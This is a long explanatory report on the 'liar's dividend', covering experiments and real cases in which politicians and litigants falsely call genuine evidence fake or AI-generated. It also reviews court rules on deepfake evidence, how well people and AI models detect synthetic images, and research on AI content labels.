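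Any reply might do better than silence, so in October 2021 the researchers compared the uncertainty statement with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. The experiment had 2,996 participants and used only written reports. The uncertainty statement produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology. The plain denial did not significantly beat the apology, but the uncertainty statement did not significantly beat the plain denial either. A politician may therefore gain little more by mentioning misinformation than by issuing a plain denial.

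Schiff and colleagues consider an apology better for public life, so they are concerned that it benefits politicians less than lying does. To measure the lie's harm to the public, they also compared belief in the scandal, which was 0.33 standard deviations lower after the uncertainty statement than after the apology. This is unsurprising because the apology admits that the story is true.

Trust in the media was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the uncertainty statement than after the apology. But in the other experiments, trust was no lower after a claim of misinformation than after silence. Schiff and colleagues suggest that an apology may raise trust, because the politician confirms what journalists reported. Trust also had limited room to fall, since only between 23 and 33 percent of those who saw no response said they trusted the media. The experiments tested single statements, so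 they can't rule out that years of such claims reduce trust.

A fact-check seemed to cancel the benefit. In a spring 2021 experiment, participants who read the uncertainty statement and then a correction rejecting it supported the politician about as much as participants did after silence. The evidence is encouraging but weak, because the uncertainty statement had raised support by only 0.08 standard deviations in that experiment, which left little for the correction to remove. Participants also saw the correction immediately, whereas people outside an experiment may see it days later or not at all.

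### A test with slurred speech

Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, thought it premature to conclude that denials fail against video. They pointed out that participants in the earlier experiments had rated half the videos as somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe what they have seen before. Deepfakes had also improved since then.

In early 2024, researchers showed people in Germany a real clip in which an American state politician, either a Republican from Texas or a Democrat from Connecticut, slurred their words. They asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologized or tried to cast doubt on the video by calling it a deepfake. The final sample had 182 people.

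On a scale from 1 to 7, those who read the deepfake claim rated the Texas politician's leadership ability at 4.39 and the Connecticut politician's at 4.07. After the apology, the ratings were 2.97 and 3.01. The difference is about one standard deviation, roughly ten times the advantage that Schiff and colleagues found for false claims over an apology with written reports.

The claim also made people more likely to think the video had been manipulated. On a scale from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated), with 4 meaning undecided, the average rose from 4.09 to 5.21 for the Texan and from 3.32 to 4.12 for the Connecticut politician. Even after the Texan's apology, which accepted that the clip was real, viewers were on average undecided about whether it had been manipulated. Slurred speech may look like a sign of tampering, which would make a false denial somewhat easier to believe.

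In the analysis by Grohmann and colleagues, belief that the clip was fake explained only 0.20 points of the 1.22-point gain in leadership ratings, or about a sixth. The analysis relies on a correlation, so some of those 0.20 points may reflect people who accepted the excuse because they already thought well of the politician.

The rest of the gain may have arisen because the apology lowered the politician's ratings, while the deepfake claim only kept them from falling. A politician who apologizes for seeming drunk at work confirms a failing that bears directly on leadership. Ratings after the deepfake claim were close to 4, the middle of the scale, which is what people might give a stranger they knew little about. A group that saw the video without any response would have helped settle this, but the experiment had none.

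The sample was also small, and 63 percent were students. None of the participants could vote for the politicians, and most were unfamiliar with them. This kept party loyalty out of the results, but it also left participants with no record or reputation to weigh against the denial. The data predate the generators that made realistic clips cheap to produce, so such a denial could be more believable today.

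Average trust in the media was about the same after the deepfake claim as after the apology. But with 182 people, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.42 standard deviations or more, so it would probably have missed a drop of 0.12, the size Schiff and colleagues found with nearly 3,000 people. Participants who thought the video was manipulated trusted the media somewhat less (a correlation of −0.20), but low trust may have led them to doubt the video.

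### Why the two results can both be right

The table shows the gain from a false claim in standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues measured support for the politician, and Grohmann and colleagues measured perceived leadership ability. The two teams also compared the denial with different things.

| Evidence of the scandal | Gain compared with silence | Gain compared with an apology |
|---|---|---|
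| Written report | 0.17 for uncertainty, 0.21 for rallying (Schiff and colleagues) | 0.10 for uncertainty (Schiff and colleagues) |
| Video | None for uncertainty; for rallying, none in 2021 and 0.14 in 2022 (Schiff and colleagues) | About 1 for uncertainty (Grohmann and colleagues) |

Neither project tested the same denial of a video against both silence and an apology. If apologizing does worse than silence, calling a video a deepfake could do much better than an apology without doing any better than silence. For the written reports, an apology seems to do about as well as silence, or slightly better, since the uncertainty statement gained 0.17 over silence and 0.10 over an apology. But those apologies were for offensive remarks, which a politician can regret without seeming incompetent. An apology for slurred speech may do more damage.

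The gap could also mean that denials have become more effective against video since 2022, as deepfakes improved and more people heard of them. The two projects differ in country, year, type of scandal, outcome measure and comparison, so their results can't show whether this happened. A politician facing a damaging video today would want to know how a deepfake claim compares with saying nothing, which Schiff and colleagues last tested in November 2022.

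### Macron and the October riots

Real disputes rarely look like these experiments. In October 2026, protests over living costs in France led to rioting and looting, which President Trump blamed on Muslim migrants without evidence. On October 21 in Qatar, President Macron accused foreign leaders of exploiting the unrest and said that "AI-generated images" had shown scenes that never happened in France. According to ABC News' *Macron blasts 'stupid' claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026), he did not say which images he meant or how he knew they were false.

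Some images did fit his description. One showed an elderly couple in their underwear, supposedly stripped and robbed by rioters. According to Summers, in *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake*, an Israeli account posted it on October 17, and the account's user admitted to the BBC that it was AI-generated. OpenAI's and Google's tools both traced it to OpenAI software, and the Paris prosecutor's office had received no report of such an attack. Full Fact's *Viral imagery of Pink Panther protester in France is AI-generated* (2026) found an AI watermark in several widely shared pictures and videos of a protester in costume. Other misleading clips did not involve AI. Lee and Summers, in *Fake footage of French riots spreads online*, found that some were old footage unrelated to events in France.

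The violence was real, and Macron did not deny it. The commentary *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that alleging fakery without naming a clip can cast doubt on far more than the speaker meant to challenge, though it concedes that this doesn't prove Macron was dismissing real footage. The experiments on warnings give this argument some support, since general notices about deepfakes made people doubt real videos. But those notices appeared alongside the videos, and nobody has measured whether Macron's remark made anyone doubt a real clip of the riots.

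An earlier incident is closer to a liar's dividend, because the adviser who blamed AI for the video of Macron's wife pushing him was casting doubt on a particular recording. The Élysée Palace later had to admit that the footage was genuine, so the claim appears to have gained it little.

### Trump and the burning ships

During the war with Iran, Trump called AI a "disinformation weapon" that Iran used well. He also wrote on Truth Social, his social media platform, that buildings and ships shown on fire were not burning and that the images were "FAKE NEWS, generated by AI", as Chopra reports.

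Iran's side and others did spread fakes. An AI video of the Burj Khalifa, a skyscraper in Dubai, collapsing had more than 12 million views by the time a Community Note on X corrected it. But Trump's claim went further than Macron's. Macron said that some images showed events that never happened, which one confirmed fake is enough to establish. Trump's post, read literally, covers every image of a burning building or ship, so a single genuine photograph of such a fire would disprove it. Readers can't judge a narrower version of his claim because he didn't identify the images.

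EBU's *AI on the frontlines* describes users flagging authentic images from the war as false while fakes spread as real. Chopra reports that social media users also wrongly accused *The New York Times* of publishing an AI-generated picture of a crowd in Tehran celebrating Iran's new supreme leader. None of this reporting links the accusations to Trump's post. People were already doubting images of the war, so it is hard to say whether his post added to their doubt or only expressed it.

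### Netanyahu's proof of life

The doubts about Netanyahu's videos in March 2026 reversed the usual pattern of the liar's dividend, in which the person in a recording calls it fake. Strangers said Netanyahu's videos were fake, and he insisted they were real.

The rumor that the Israeli prime minister had died began before anyone counted his fingers in footage of his March 12 press briefing. On March 9, people claimed that Iranian missiles had killed his brother, and others noticed that two American envoys had canceled a visit to Israel. On March 11, he missed a military cabinet meeting. By the time of the briefing, some viewers already had reasons to look for signs of a cover-up. On March 13, an account called "The Kremlin" shared a screenshot of what looked like a post from the prime minister's office saying that his status was "UNCONFIRMED". Tuquero found only one version of the screenshot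 and no news reports about the supposed post.

The Online Citizen's *Netizens cry deepfake as Netanyahu posts videos* (2026) reports that Reuters confirmed the visit with the café, which supplied photographs and surveillance footage from that day. The criticism continued despite this evidence from outside the government. According to BOOM, the café video backfired because Grok and the rumors had already made people ready to distrust it.

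Netanyahu responded to the false claims with three videos between March 15 and 17. In the last, the American ambassador, Mike Huckabee, said Trump had asked him to make sure Netanyahu was okay. On March 15, Iran's state news agency reported a vow by the Revolutionary Guards to kill Netanyahu if he was still alive. This suggests the rumor had reached official statements, though the Guards may simply have been taunting him. No reporting shows that the rumor changed the course of the war.

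A similar doubt had worse consequences in Gabon. Schiff and colleagues note that after a video showed the president in good health, a claim that it was a deepfake helped spur a failed military coup.

### Telling a lie from a mistake

A person shown in a recording usually knows whether the event took place. If they call genuine footage fake, they are probably lying, unless they have forgotten the event or believe someone altered the clip. A stranger who sees a sixth finger in a blurry frame doesn't know whether the event happened and may simply be wrong. Most people who doubted Netanyahu's videos were presumably in this position. Politicians who comment on other people's footage, as Macron and Trump did, are harder to classify, because they may have official information about the event but know nothing about a particular clip.

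An account may also spread a popular doubt, whether or not its owner believes it, because some platforms, including X, pay users according to the engagement their posts attract, as Chopra notes. Someone who doubted the videos because they wanted Netanyahu dead wasn't lying, but wasn't weighing the evidence fairly.

Liars don't necessarily stick to a claim of fakery longer than honest doubters do. Many of those who doubted Netanyahu ignored good evidence, while the Élysée dropped its denial. A more useful sign is whether the speaker names the item and gives a reason that others can check. The claim about the sixth finger did both, so forensic researchers could show that it was mistaken, while Trump's post did neither. But careful liars can also give reasons, and an honest person may have a hunch they can't explain.

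New evidence can change the mind of someone who honestly mistook real content for a fake, but a liar already knows the truth. Fact-checking a liar is therefore useful mainly for the audience, as in the experiment where a correction removed the politician's gain. Within that audience, people who already tend to call things fake are easier for a liar to persuade.

Public cases are a poor guide to how often false denials work, because we know a denial was false only when someone has shown that the recording is genuine, and the most successful denials may never be disproved. Schiff and colleagues mention videos of disputed authenticity showing a Malaysian deputy minister and a Brazilian governor. In such cases, the politician could be the victim of a fake or could be lying successfully, so a count of liar's dividends based on news reports would have to leave them out.

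## Costs in courts, human rights work and news

A judge has to rule on a disputed video, while most people can leave the question open. Judges also have procedures for testing claims of fakery, so court cases show what people can achieve by making such claims when they have to give reasons.

### How a recording becomes evidence

In American federal courts, a party that wants to use a recording must first authenticate it under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the recording is what the party says it is, and testimony from someone who was there is usually enough. Rule 902 waives this step for some items, such as newspapers and sealed public records. If the judge admits the recording, the jury decides how far to believe it.

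This arrangement produces few false alarms at the first stage because judges exclude little, and it relies on the other side to expose a fake in front of the jury. AI strains that system because an honest witness can now vouch for a fake, for instance by recognizing a cloned voice. Jesse Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules. Its *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) includes a draft note warning that a witness with knowledge of the events may sincerely mistake a deepfake for the real thing.

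### What an unsupported claim can achieve

Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died after his Tesla crashed in 2018 with its Autopilot system on. His family sued Tesla in California and wanted to question Elon Musk under oath about recorded statements he had made on Autopilot's safety. Tesla's lawyers answered that Musk, like many public figures, was the subject of many deepfakes. Reuters reported in April 2023 that Judge Evette Pennypacker found this argument "deeply troubling", since it would let famous people say what they liked in public and disown the recordings later. She tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions for up to three hours, but the family had needed a ruling to overcome the argument.

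A similar claim got further in *Lee v. City of Troy*, a federal case in New York. Defense counsel told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The defendant won, and the court dealt with the remark only afterward, overturning the judgment in 2021, as Furman recounts. Nobody can tell whether the remark decided the trial.

Judges can also stop lawyers from spreading general doubt. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a trial judge's refusal to let the defense demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message. The defense had not connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. Jurors who watched it would have been much like the people in Ternovski's experiments, who doubted a real video after reading a general notice about deepfakes.

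Canadian judges have taken a similar approach. In *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, the lawyer Kyla Lee (2026) describes new guidance that judges should neither accept a claim of fakery merely because the technology exists nor dismiss it out of hand. She cites *R. v. Medow*, in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. Mach (2026) reports in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* that lawyers expect more such claims in Canada.

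A claim of fakery can help the person who makes it even if the judges reject it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026), a study of the International Criminal Court, uses the term "synthetic doubt" for a challenge to evidence on the ground that AI may have made or altered it. Such a challenge may delay the trial, force the parties to pay for experts, and lead judges to give an authentic recording less weight. Experts may need the original file, the device, the platform's records and a history of everyone who handled the recording. A prosecutor's office can often afford that work, but a defense team or a local journalist may not be able to. Dashti argues from incentives and does not measure these effects.

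### Fabricated evidence in real cases

Courts can't ignore claims of fakery, because some parties submit fakes. *Can You Trust What You See?* mentions a California court that rejected an AI-generated video of a supposed witness and penalized its submission. The video showed a real person giving fabricated testimony.

*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Texas case in which a confidential informant gave the federal government fabricated audiovisual material, and a grand jury indicted someone for something that had never happened. The government later dropped the case without giving a reason on the docket. The fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Brinsa, a commentator, stresses that nobody has shown that the informant used AI, and he found no sign that a forensic examination exposed the material.

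The rules committee learned of that case because a judge mentioned it in a survey. Only fifteen of the federal judges who responded reported having dealt with deepfake issues, according to Furman. This suggests that open disputes were rare, but the count leaves out any fakes that nobody noticed and any real recordings that lawyers gave up on because they expected an expensive dispute.

### How much a doubter should have to show

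The American committee has drafted a possible Rule 901(c) for such disputes. Under the draft, a party who says that generative AI fabricated an item must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did. The side offering the item must then convince the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than usual. A bare claim of "deepfake" would fail at the first step, so the draft would allow challenges based on doubt about a particular item but not on blanket suspicion.

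The committee has not proposed the rule. In May 2026 it decided to keep refining the text and hold it in reserve because courts had seen so few cases. It also postponed Rule 707, which covers material a party openly presents as AI output, such as a facial recognition match. Rule 707 would apply the standards for expert testimony to that output when no expert presents it.

The committee then scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether either rule is necessary, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a paper by the advocacy group Lawyers for Civil Justice. That month OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could challenge the courts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). But Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching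 toward mothballing" the project, amid worries about burdens on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI. For now, judges handle deepfake claims under the existing rules.

The first step of Rule 901(c) could be hard on a party who has good reason for doubt but no access to the original file. Dashti proposes a lower bar for the ICC, whose treaty forbids judges to shift the burden of proof onto the accused. Under his proposal, the party offering a recording first explains where it came from and how investigators preserved it. The other side must then give a concrete reason for doubt, such as a platform's AI label that conflicts with the account of the recording's origin, but need not prove anything. The judges order a closer review only after this step, in proportion to how much the recording matters. They should not dismiss an objection as too vague if it is vague because the party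 offering the recording controls the file.

No ICC chamber had yet ruled on a deepfake objection, so Dashti tested his scheme on imagined cases. The court does rely on footage that could face such objections. Its 2017 arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud Al-Werfalli drew on videos from social media.

### Judging exhibits by eye

Legal disputes often depend on ordinary photographs of a dented car or a spoiled meal. *Can You Trust What You See?* tested how well people can tell such photographs from AI-generated ones. The researchers collected 200 real photographs in ten categories and made matching fakes with six image generators. They told 136 adults without forensic training that some images might be AI-generated, then showed each of them ten real images and ten fakes. Participants could answer "unsure", and the error rates exclude those answers (5.4 percent).

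Participants rejected 35.8 percent of the real photographs and accepted 34.6 percent of the fakes. The table gives the results for all images and for four of the categories, with d′ and c calculated from the published rates. A negative c means that participants leaned toward answering "synthetic".

| Exhibit | Real images rejected | Fakes accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten categories | 35.8% | 34.6% | 0.76 | −0.02 |
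| Receipts and lists | 51.3% | 29.1% | 0.52 | −0.29 |
| Car damage | 38.0% | 27.8% | 0.89 | −0.14 |
| Electronics damage | 31.2% | 43.1% | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Product defects | 27.5% | 35.1% | 0.98 | 0.11 |

In categories where people rejected more of the real images, they tended to accept fewer of the fakes (a correlation of −0.60 across the ten categories). Bond and DePaulo found a similar trade-off across studies of lie detection.

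Participants did worst on receipts, rejecting more than half of the real ones. People who rejected a real receipt pointed to creases, warped paper or crooked text, which are normal on thermal paper that has been in a pocket. Advice to look for odd text would probably not help, because participants were already doing so. Nearly all the written explanations were in Chinese, so unfamiliarity with foreign receipts may account for some of the errors.

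Among 1,000 exhibits, 20 of them fake, people with these overall error rates would reject about 351 real photographs and catch 13 fakes. A jury would do better, since it also hears witnesses and sees other evidence. The test is closer to the work of an online shop or an insurer, where an employee may decide from a photograph alone. Some customers have reportedly sent shops AI-altered pictures of rotten goods to get refunds. An honest customer whose photograph looks wrong may lose the refund, and no one will pay an expert to settle a dispute over something as cheap as a kettle.

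GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL judged all 1,400 images and did not reject a single real one. But they caught only 32 to 58 percent of the fakes, and an average of 5.9 percent of those from the hardest generator. Not all AI models are this lenient, since Claude Opus 4.8 rejected most of the real photographs in the portrait test. Newer models may behave differently, and a shop that switches models could go from accepting nearly every fake to rejecting most honest customers.

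Requiring two tools to agree can reduce false alarms. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) tested four detectors and a watermark check on 200 real and 200 AI-generated images. Individual detectors flagged 0 to 19 percent of the real images as AI-generated.

| Methods that must flag an image | Real images flagged | Fakes caught |
|---|---|---|
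| At least one | 28% | 98% |
| At least two | 2% | 91.5% |
| At least three | 0% | 69% |

Even the two-tool rule would flag about 20 real images along with 18 fakes in the stream of 1,000 exhibits. Ali's real photographs had been on Flickr since 2014 or earlier, and all the fakes came from a single generator. Recent phones use AI to sharpen ordinary pictures, so the tools might flag more of today's real photographs.

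### Evidence of abuses

Human rights investigators face the same doubts with fewer resources than courts have. WITNESS runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists, fact-checkers and human rights defenders with media forensics experts. In a panel discussion published by WITNESS in 2026, its director, Sam Gregory, said that in a third of the cases reaching the Force, people deny that a real event occurred, leaving human rights and humanitarian workers to prove that it did.

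Proving that something is real is harder than finding signs of AI. Wojciak and anlen (2025) of WITNESS explain in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* that a tool's failure to find AI doesn't rule out other kinds of deception, such as an impersonator. Experts therefore need local knowledge and other evidence. In one case, a native Spanish-speaking linguist used speech rhythms and grammar to help confirm that a disputed recording of former Bolivian president Evo Morales was authentic.

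The quality and content of the files make this work harder. The Force once received security camera footage of an Israeli strike in Tehran that someone had filmed off a monitor. Each copy removes traces that detectors rely on, and many detectors look for flaws in faces, so they are of little use for an explosion at night. Gregory estimated that the best tools are 85 to 90 percent accurate, and only with good-quality files in major languages.

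Harmless editing can also cause false alarms. In Georgia, a video used as evidence in a case against protesters triggered an AI warning because someone had blurred parts of it and circled a detail in red. Experts explained that these were ordinary edits. The false alarm would have helped the protesters, so human rights groups can't assume that such mistakes always favor the authorities. Gregory also described people who make a playful AI image of a real protest. Others share it as a photograph, and some viewers who discover that it is fake conclude that the protest never happened.

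The one-third figure describes the Force's caseload, which isn't a random sample of clips. People send it very important items that are already disputed and that they couldn't settle themselves. Suppose people post 100,000 real clips and 5,000 fakes from a conflict, and the Force receives 20 of the real ones and 40 of the fakes. Disputed real clips would make up a third of its cases, though only one real clip in 5,000 had reached it. The share would rise if more groups learned that the Force could help with denials, even if the number of denials stayed the same.

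Wojciak and anlen write that false labeling of authentic content is growing faster than AI manipulation. They give no counts, so this is an impression from their cases. Estimates of how much content is AI-generated can also differ widely between caseloads, even for the same war. Gregory said that AI content was potentially a majority of what fact-checkers handled in the current Middle East conflicts, while AFP found AI in no more than a quarter of its debunks.

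### A news photograph that readers took for AI

News organizations may lose readers when people doubt real pictures. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, had 2,870 British adults read a real article about protests in California from *The Conversation*, a news site that publishes academics. Some saw the original agency photograph, with or without its credit, and others saw a closely matched AI image. Participants chose whether to receive the outlet's weekly newsletter. They then answered whether the image was AI-generated, with no "unsure" option, and rated the outlet.

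Among participants who saw the real photograph without a credit, 47.2 percent said it was AI-generated. The share was 45.8 percent for the unlabeled AI image, so participants couldn't tell the two apart. When the real photograph carried the agency's credit, the share was 42.9 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

Among people who saw the uncredited real photograph, 31.3 percent of those who took it for AI asked for the newsletter, compared with 41.1 percent of those who thought it was real. Adena and colleagues summarize the fall as about 10 percentage points in both demand and perceived quality, but their detailed results show a larger gap in quality for this photograph. About 23 percent of those who took it for AI rated the outlet low for trustworthiness, compared with about 5 percent of the others.

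If the belief caused the whole difference in demand, the outlet lost 4.6 sign-ups per 100 readers, or about one in nine of those it would otherwise have gained. But the researchers didn't assign the belief at random. People who already distrusted the outlet, or the news in general, may have been readier both to call the photograph AI and to turn down the newsletter. Readers also rated quality after answering the question about AI, and that question may have prompted some of them to rate the outlet lower.

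Adena and colleagues tried to isolate cause and effect with the captions, which they did assign at random. The credit made people slightly less likely to call the real photograph AI, and a notice on the AI image made them slightly more likely to call that one AI. Together these moved beliefs by about 10 percentage points. Participants whom the captions pushed toward "AI" rated the outlet significantly lower, but the estimate for newsletter demand was too imprecise to show an effect. If believing an image is AI lowers demand by 10 points, a 10-point change in belief would lower average demand by only one point, and the experiment could rule out only average effects larger than about 5.5 to 7.8 points.

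The result for quality also has a weakness, because readers may think less of an outlet that announces its use of AI if they suspect it of cutting costs, whatever they believe about the picture. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that many people mistake a real news photograph for an AI-generated one, moderate evidence that the mistake lowers their opinion of the outlet, and weaker evidence that the outlet loses readers as a result. All of this evidence comes from one article and one photograph.

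Doubt may even help some outlets. Adena and colleagues cite a field experiment by Campante and others in which drawing attention to AI-generated misinformation increased engagement with major news outlets. This fits Simon and Altay's suggestion that worried readers will turn to sources they already trust. But an outlet could still lose readers who think its own pictures are fake.

Surveys of trust can't yet separate these effects. Trust in news has fallen in many countries since 2015, including Britain, but the decline began years before realistic image generators existed. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for 2025, 40 percent of people across 48 markets said they trusted most news most of the time. That share had not changed in two years, even as AI images became common. But the interviews took place early in 2025, before Veo 3 and Sora 2 made convincing video with sound easy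 to produce. The question was also about news as a whole, and people can trust a news organization while doubting a stranger's video of the same event.

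## What labels on AI-made content change

An AI label is a visible notice that AI made or altered an item. Labels could help viewers tell synthetic items from authentic ones because they provide evidence that viewers often can't get by looking. General warnings, by contrast, mostly make people more likely to call anything fake. Governments and platforms hope labels will do more than they did in Adena and colleagues' experiment, where disclosing that a news picture was AI-generated made readers only slightly more likely to identify it as AI-generated.

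A label also affects the items that don't carry one. On a platform that labels AI images, a viewer who sees an image without a label has some reason to think it is a photograph. How strong that reason is depends on coverage, the share of synthetic items that carry a label, and on the mislabeling rate, the share of authentic items that wrongly carry one:

**odds that a labeled item is synthetic = odds beforehand × coverage / mislabeling rate**

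**odds that an unlabeled item is synthetic = odds beforehand × (1 − coverage) / (1 − mislabeling rate)**

Suppose a tenth of the items in a feed are synthetic, and labels appear on 60 percent of the synthetic items and, by mistake, on 1 percent of the others. A labeled item then has an 87 percent chance of being synthetic, and an unlabeled one has a 4.3 percent chance, compared with 10 percent if there were no labels. If labels appear on only 5 percent of synthetic items, an unlabeled item still has about a 9.6 percent chance of being synthetic, so a missing label is almost no evidence that the item isn't synthetic.

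Labeling some content as AI-made can lead people to trust unlabeled content more, which researchers call the implied authenticity effect. The idea comes from research on fact-checking, in which warnings on some false headlines made people believe unmarked headlines more. First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* raised the same worry about manipulated media. But trusting unlabeled content more is a mistake only if viewers overestimate how much AI-made content gets labeled.

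### Who has to label, and how much goes unlabeled

Since August 2, 2026, companies in the European Union that make or use AI have had to label content that looks authentic but isn't, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires machine-readable marks in AI output and disclosure of deepfakes. It exempts some standard edits and adapts the rules for obvious art, fiction and satire. BriefTea's short news item *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* gives December 2, 2026 as the start of the marking duties. The later date may apply to only part of the law, since in June the European Parliament adopted amendments that, according to Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, mainly bought more time.

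China has required both visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated text, images, audio and video since September 2025. *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, reports that China also penalizes people who label human-made content as AI-generated. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in September 2024, requires the AI providers it covers to put hidden disclosures in generated images, video and audio, and to offer users a visible one. A US federal order that promoted watermarking lasted from 2023 to 2025.

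Platforms leave much AI-made content unlabeled. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which researchers uploaded files containing standard signals of AI origin. The platforms labeled 61 percent of them. Of the deepfakes that experts identified in the audit's sample of high-risk topics, only 33 percent carried a platform's label.

Platforms rely heavily on uploaders to declare their use of AI, and someone who wants to deceive people won't do that. So the unlabeled fakes probably include a large share of the deceptive ones. A viewer who knows what share of a platform's AI-made content is labeled on average should put less weight on a missing label when the uploader has a motive to lie.

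### What a label does to the item that carries it

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed each of 7,579 Americans a social media post with an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. In the first of two experiments, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations compared with no label, while "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27 and "False" by 0.23. In the second, a label with both the AI disclosure and a warning that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post.

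Every image in these experiments was misleading, so a label looked useful whenever it made people doubt the post. The results can't show whether a label would also make people doubt something true.

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) had 1,976 Americans each rate 16 headlines, half true and half false. People had written half of each kind, and ChatGPT had written the rest. The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by an average of 2.66 percentage points, with similar effects on true and false headlines. A "False" label on false headlines lowered ratings by 9.33 points, so participants didn't treat the two labels as equivalent.

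In one group, the researchers also put the AI label on half of the human-written headlines. Accuracy ratings for those headlines fell by 0.12 to 0.20 points on a six-point scale, depending on the comparison, about as much as for correctly labeled AI-written headlines (0.17). The label caused the drop, since without labels participants rated the AI-written headlines as slightly more accurate than the human-written ones.

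A second experiment, with 3,003 people in the United States and Britain, tested why the label lowers people's ratings of headlines. The label had no significant effect on participants who read that "AI-generated" meant a journalist had written the article and AI had polished it, or that AI had drafted it from a journalist's sources. Participants who read that AI had chosen the topic and written everything marked the headlines down about as much as those who got no explanation. Altay and Gilardi conclude that people who see an AI label without an explanation assume that AI did all the work.

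AI labels are a problem for photographers and newsrooms that use AI for small edits. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their images. The new wording is vaguer, so it no longer describes some real photographs as AI-made, but it also gives viewers less information about the fakes.

### What labels do to everything else

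Pawelczyk and colleagues designed their experiment to measure the implied authenticity effect. In April 2025, 877 German Instagram users each saw 12 posts, mostly about politics. Six showed real news photographs, and six showed images that AI had generated or altered, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. One group saw no labels. The others saw either "AI-generated" or "Misleading" on three of the six AI images, chosen at random. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had happened.

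The two labels lowered the perceived authenticity of the labeled images by similar amounts, 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations, or about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seeing labels raised the ratings of unlabeled images by 0.019, about a fifth as much.

The increase was smaller than the labels justified. Three of the nine unlabeled images were AI-generated, so someone who knew how the labels worked and had no other clue would have lowered their estimate of the chance that an unlabeled image was AI-generated from 50 to 33 percent. Participants didn't know what share of the AI images had labels, and they probably noticed clues in the pictures, but there is little sign that they trusted missing labels too much.

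The added trust also seems to have gone mostly to real photographs. Trust in them rose by 0.024, which was statistically significant, while trust in unlabeled AI images rose by 0.011, which was not. The experiment was too small to establish that these increases differ. If they do, the implied authenticity effect partly counteracts blanket suspicion by making people more willing to believe real photographs.

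Other experiments have had mixed results on how large the effect is and whether it exists. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. Labels lowered belief in posts even when the claims were true, and partial labeling made unlabeled content seem more authentic. Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect on unlabeled headlines in either of their experiments. Text may differ from pictures because people may not treat a headline as evidence the way they treat a photograph.

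*It Works When It Works* suggests another reason why the effect can be hard to find. In its second experiment, seeing labeled AI images led people to infer that later unlabeled images were more likely to be human-made, but it also made them more skeptical in general. These two effects nearly canceled out. Either could be stronger in other settings, which may be why clearly disclosed AI videos made viewers doubt the real videos that followed in the feed-like experiment described earlier. Filling a feed with AI labels may remind people how much AI content there is, and so make them more suspicious of everything else.

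### When labels cut errors and when they move them

The earlier example of 1,000 items, 100 of them synthetic, can show how these effects combine. Suppose again that viewers have a d′ of 1 and consider both kinds of error equally bad. They call every labeled item synthetic and judge the rest by appearance, with a threshold that depends on how likely they think an unlabeled item is to be synthetic. The suspicious viewer wrongly believes that half of all items are synthetic, and the accurate viewer knows that a tenth are.

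| Viewer | Fakes labeled | Real items mislabeled | Real items rejected (of 900) | Fakes believed (of 100) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | None | None | 278 | 31 | 309 |
| Suspicious | 60% | 1% | 80 | 26 | 106 |
| Suspicious, assumes 95% coverage | 33% | 1% | 9 | 67 | 76 |
| Suspicious, assumes 1% mislabeling | 60% | 15% | 196 | 26 | 222 |
| Accurate | None | None | 3 | 96 | 99 |
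| Accurate | 60% | 1% | 9 | 40 | 49 |
| Accurate, assumes 1% mislabeling | 60% | 15% | 135 | 40 | 175 |

Good labels help both viewers. The suspicious viewer's errors fall from 309 to 106, almost entirely because this viewer rejects fewer real items. When an item has no label, the viewer has a reason to be less suspicious of it.

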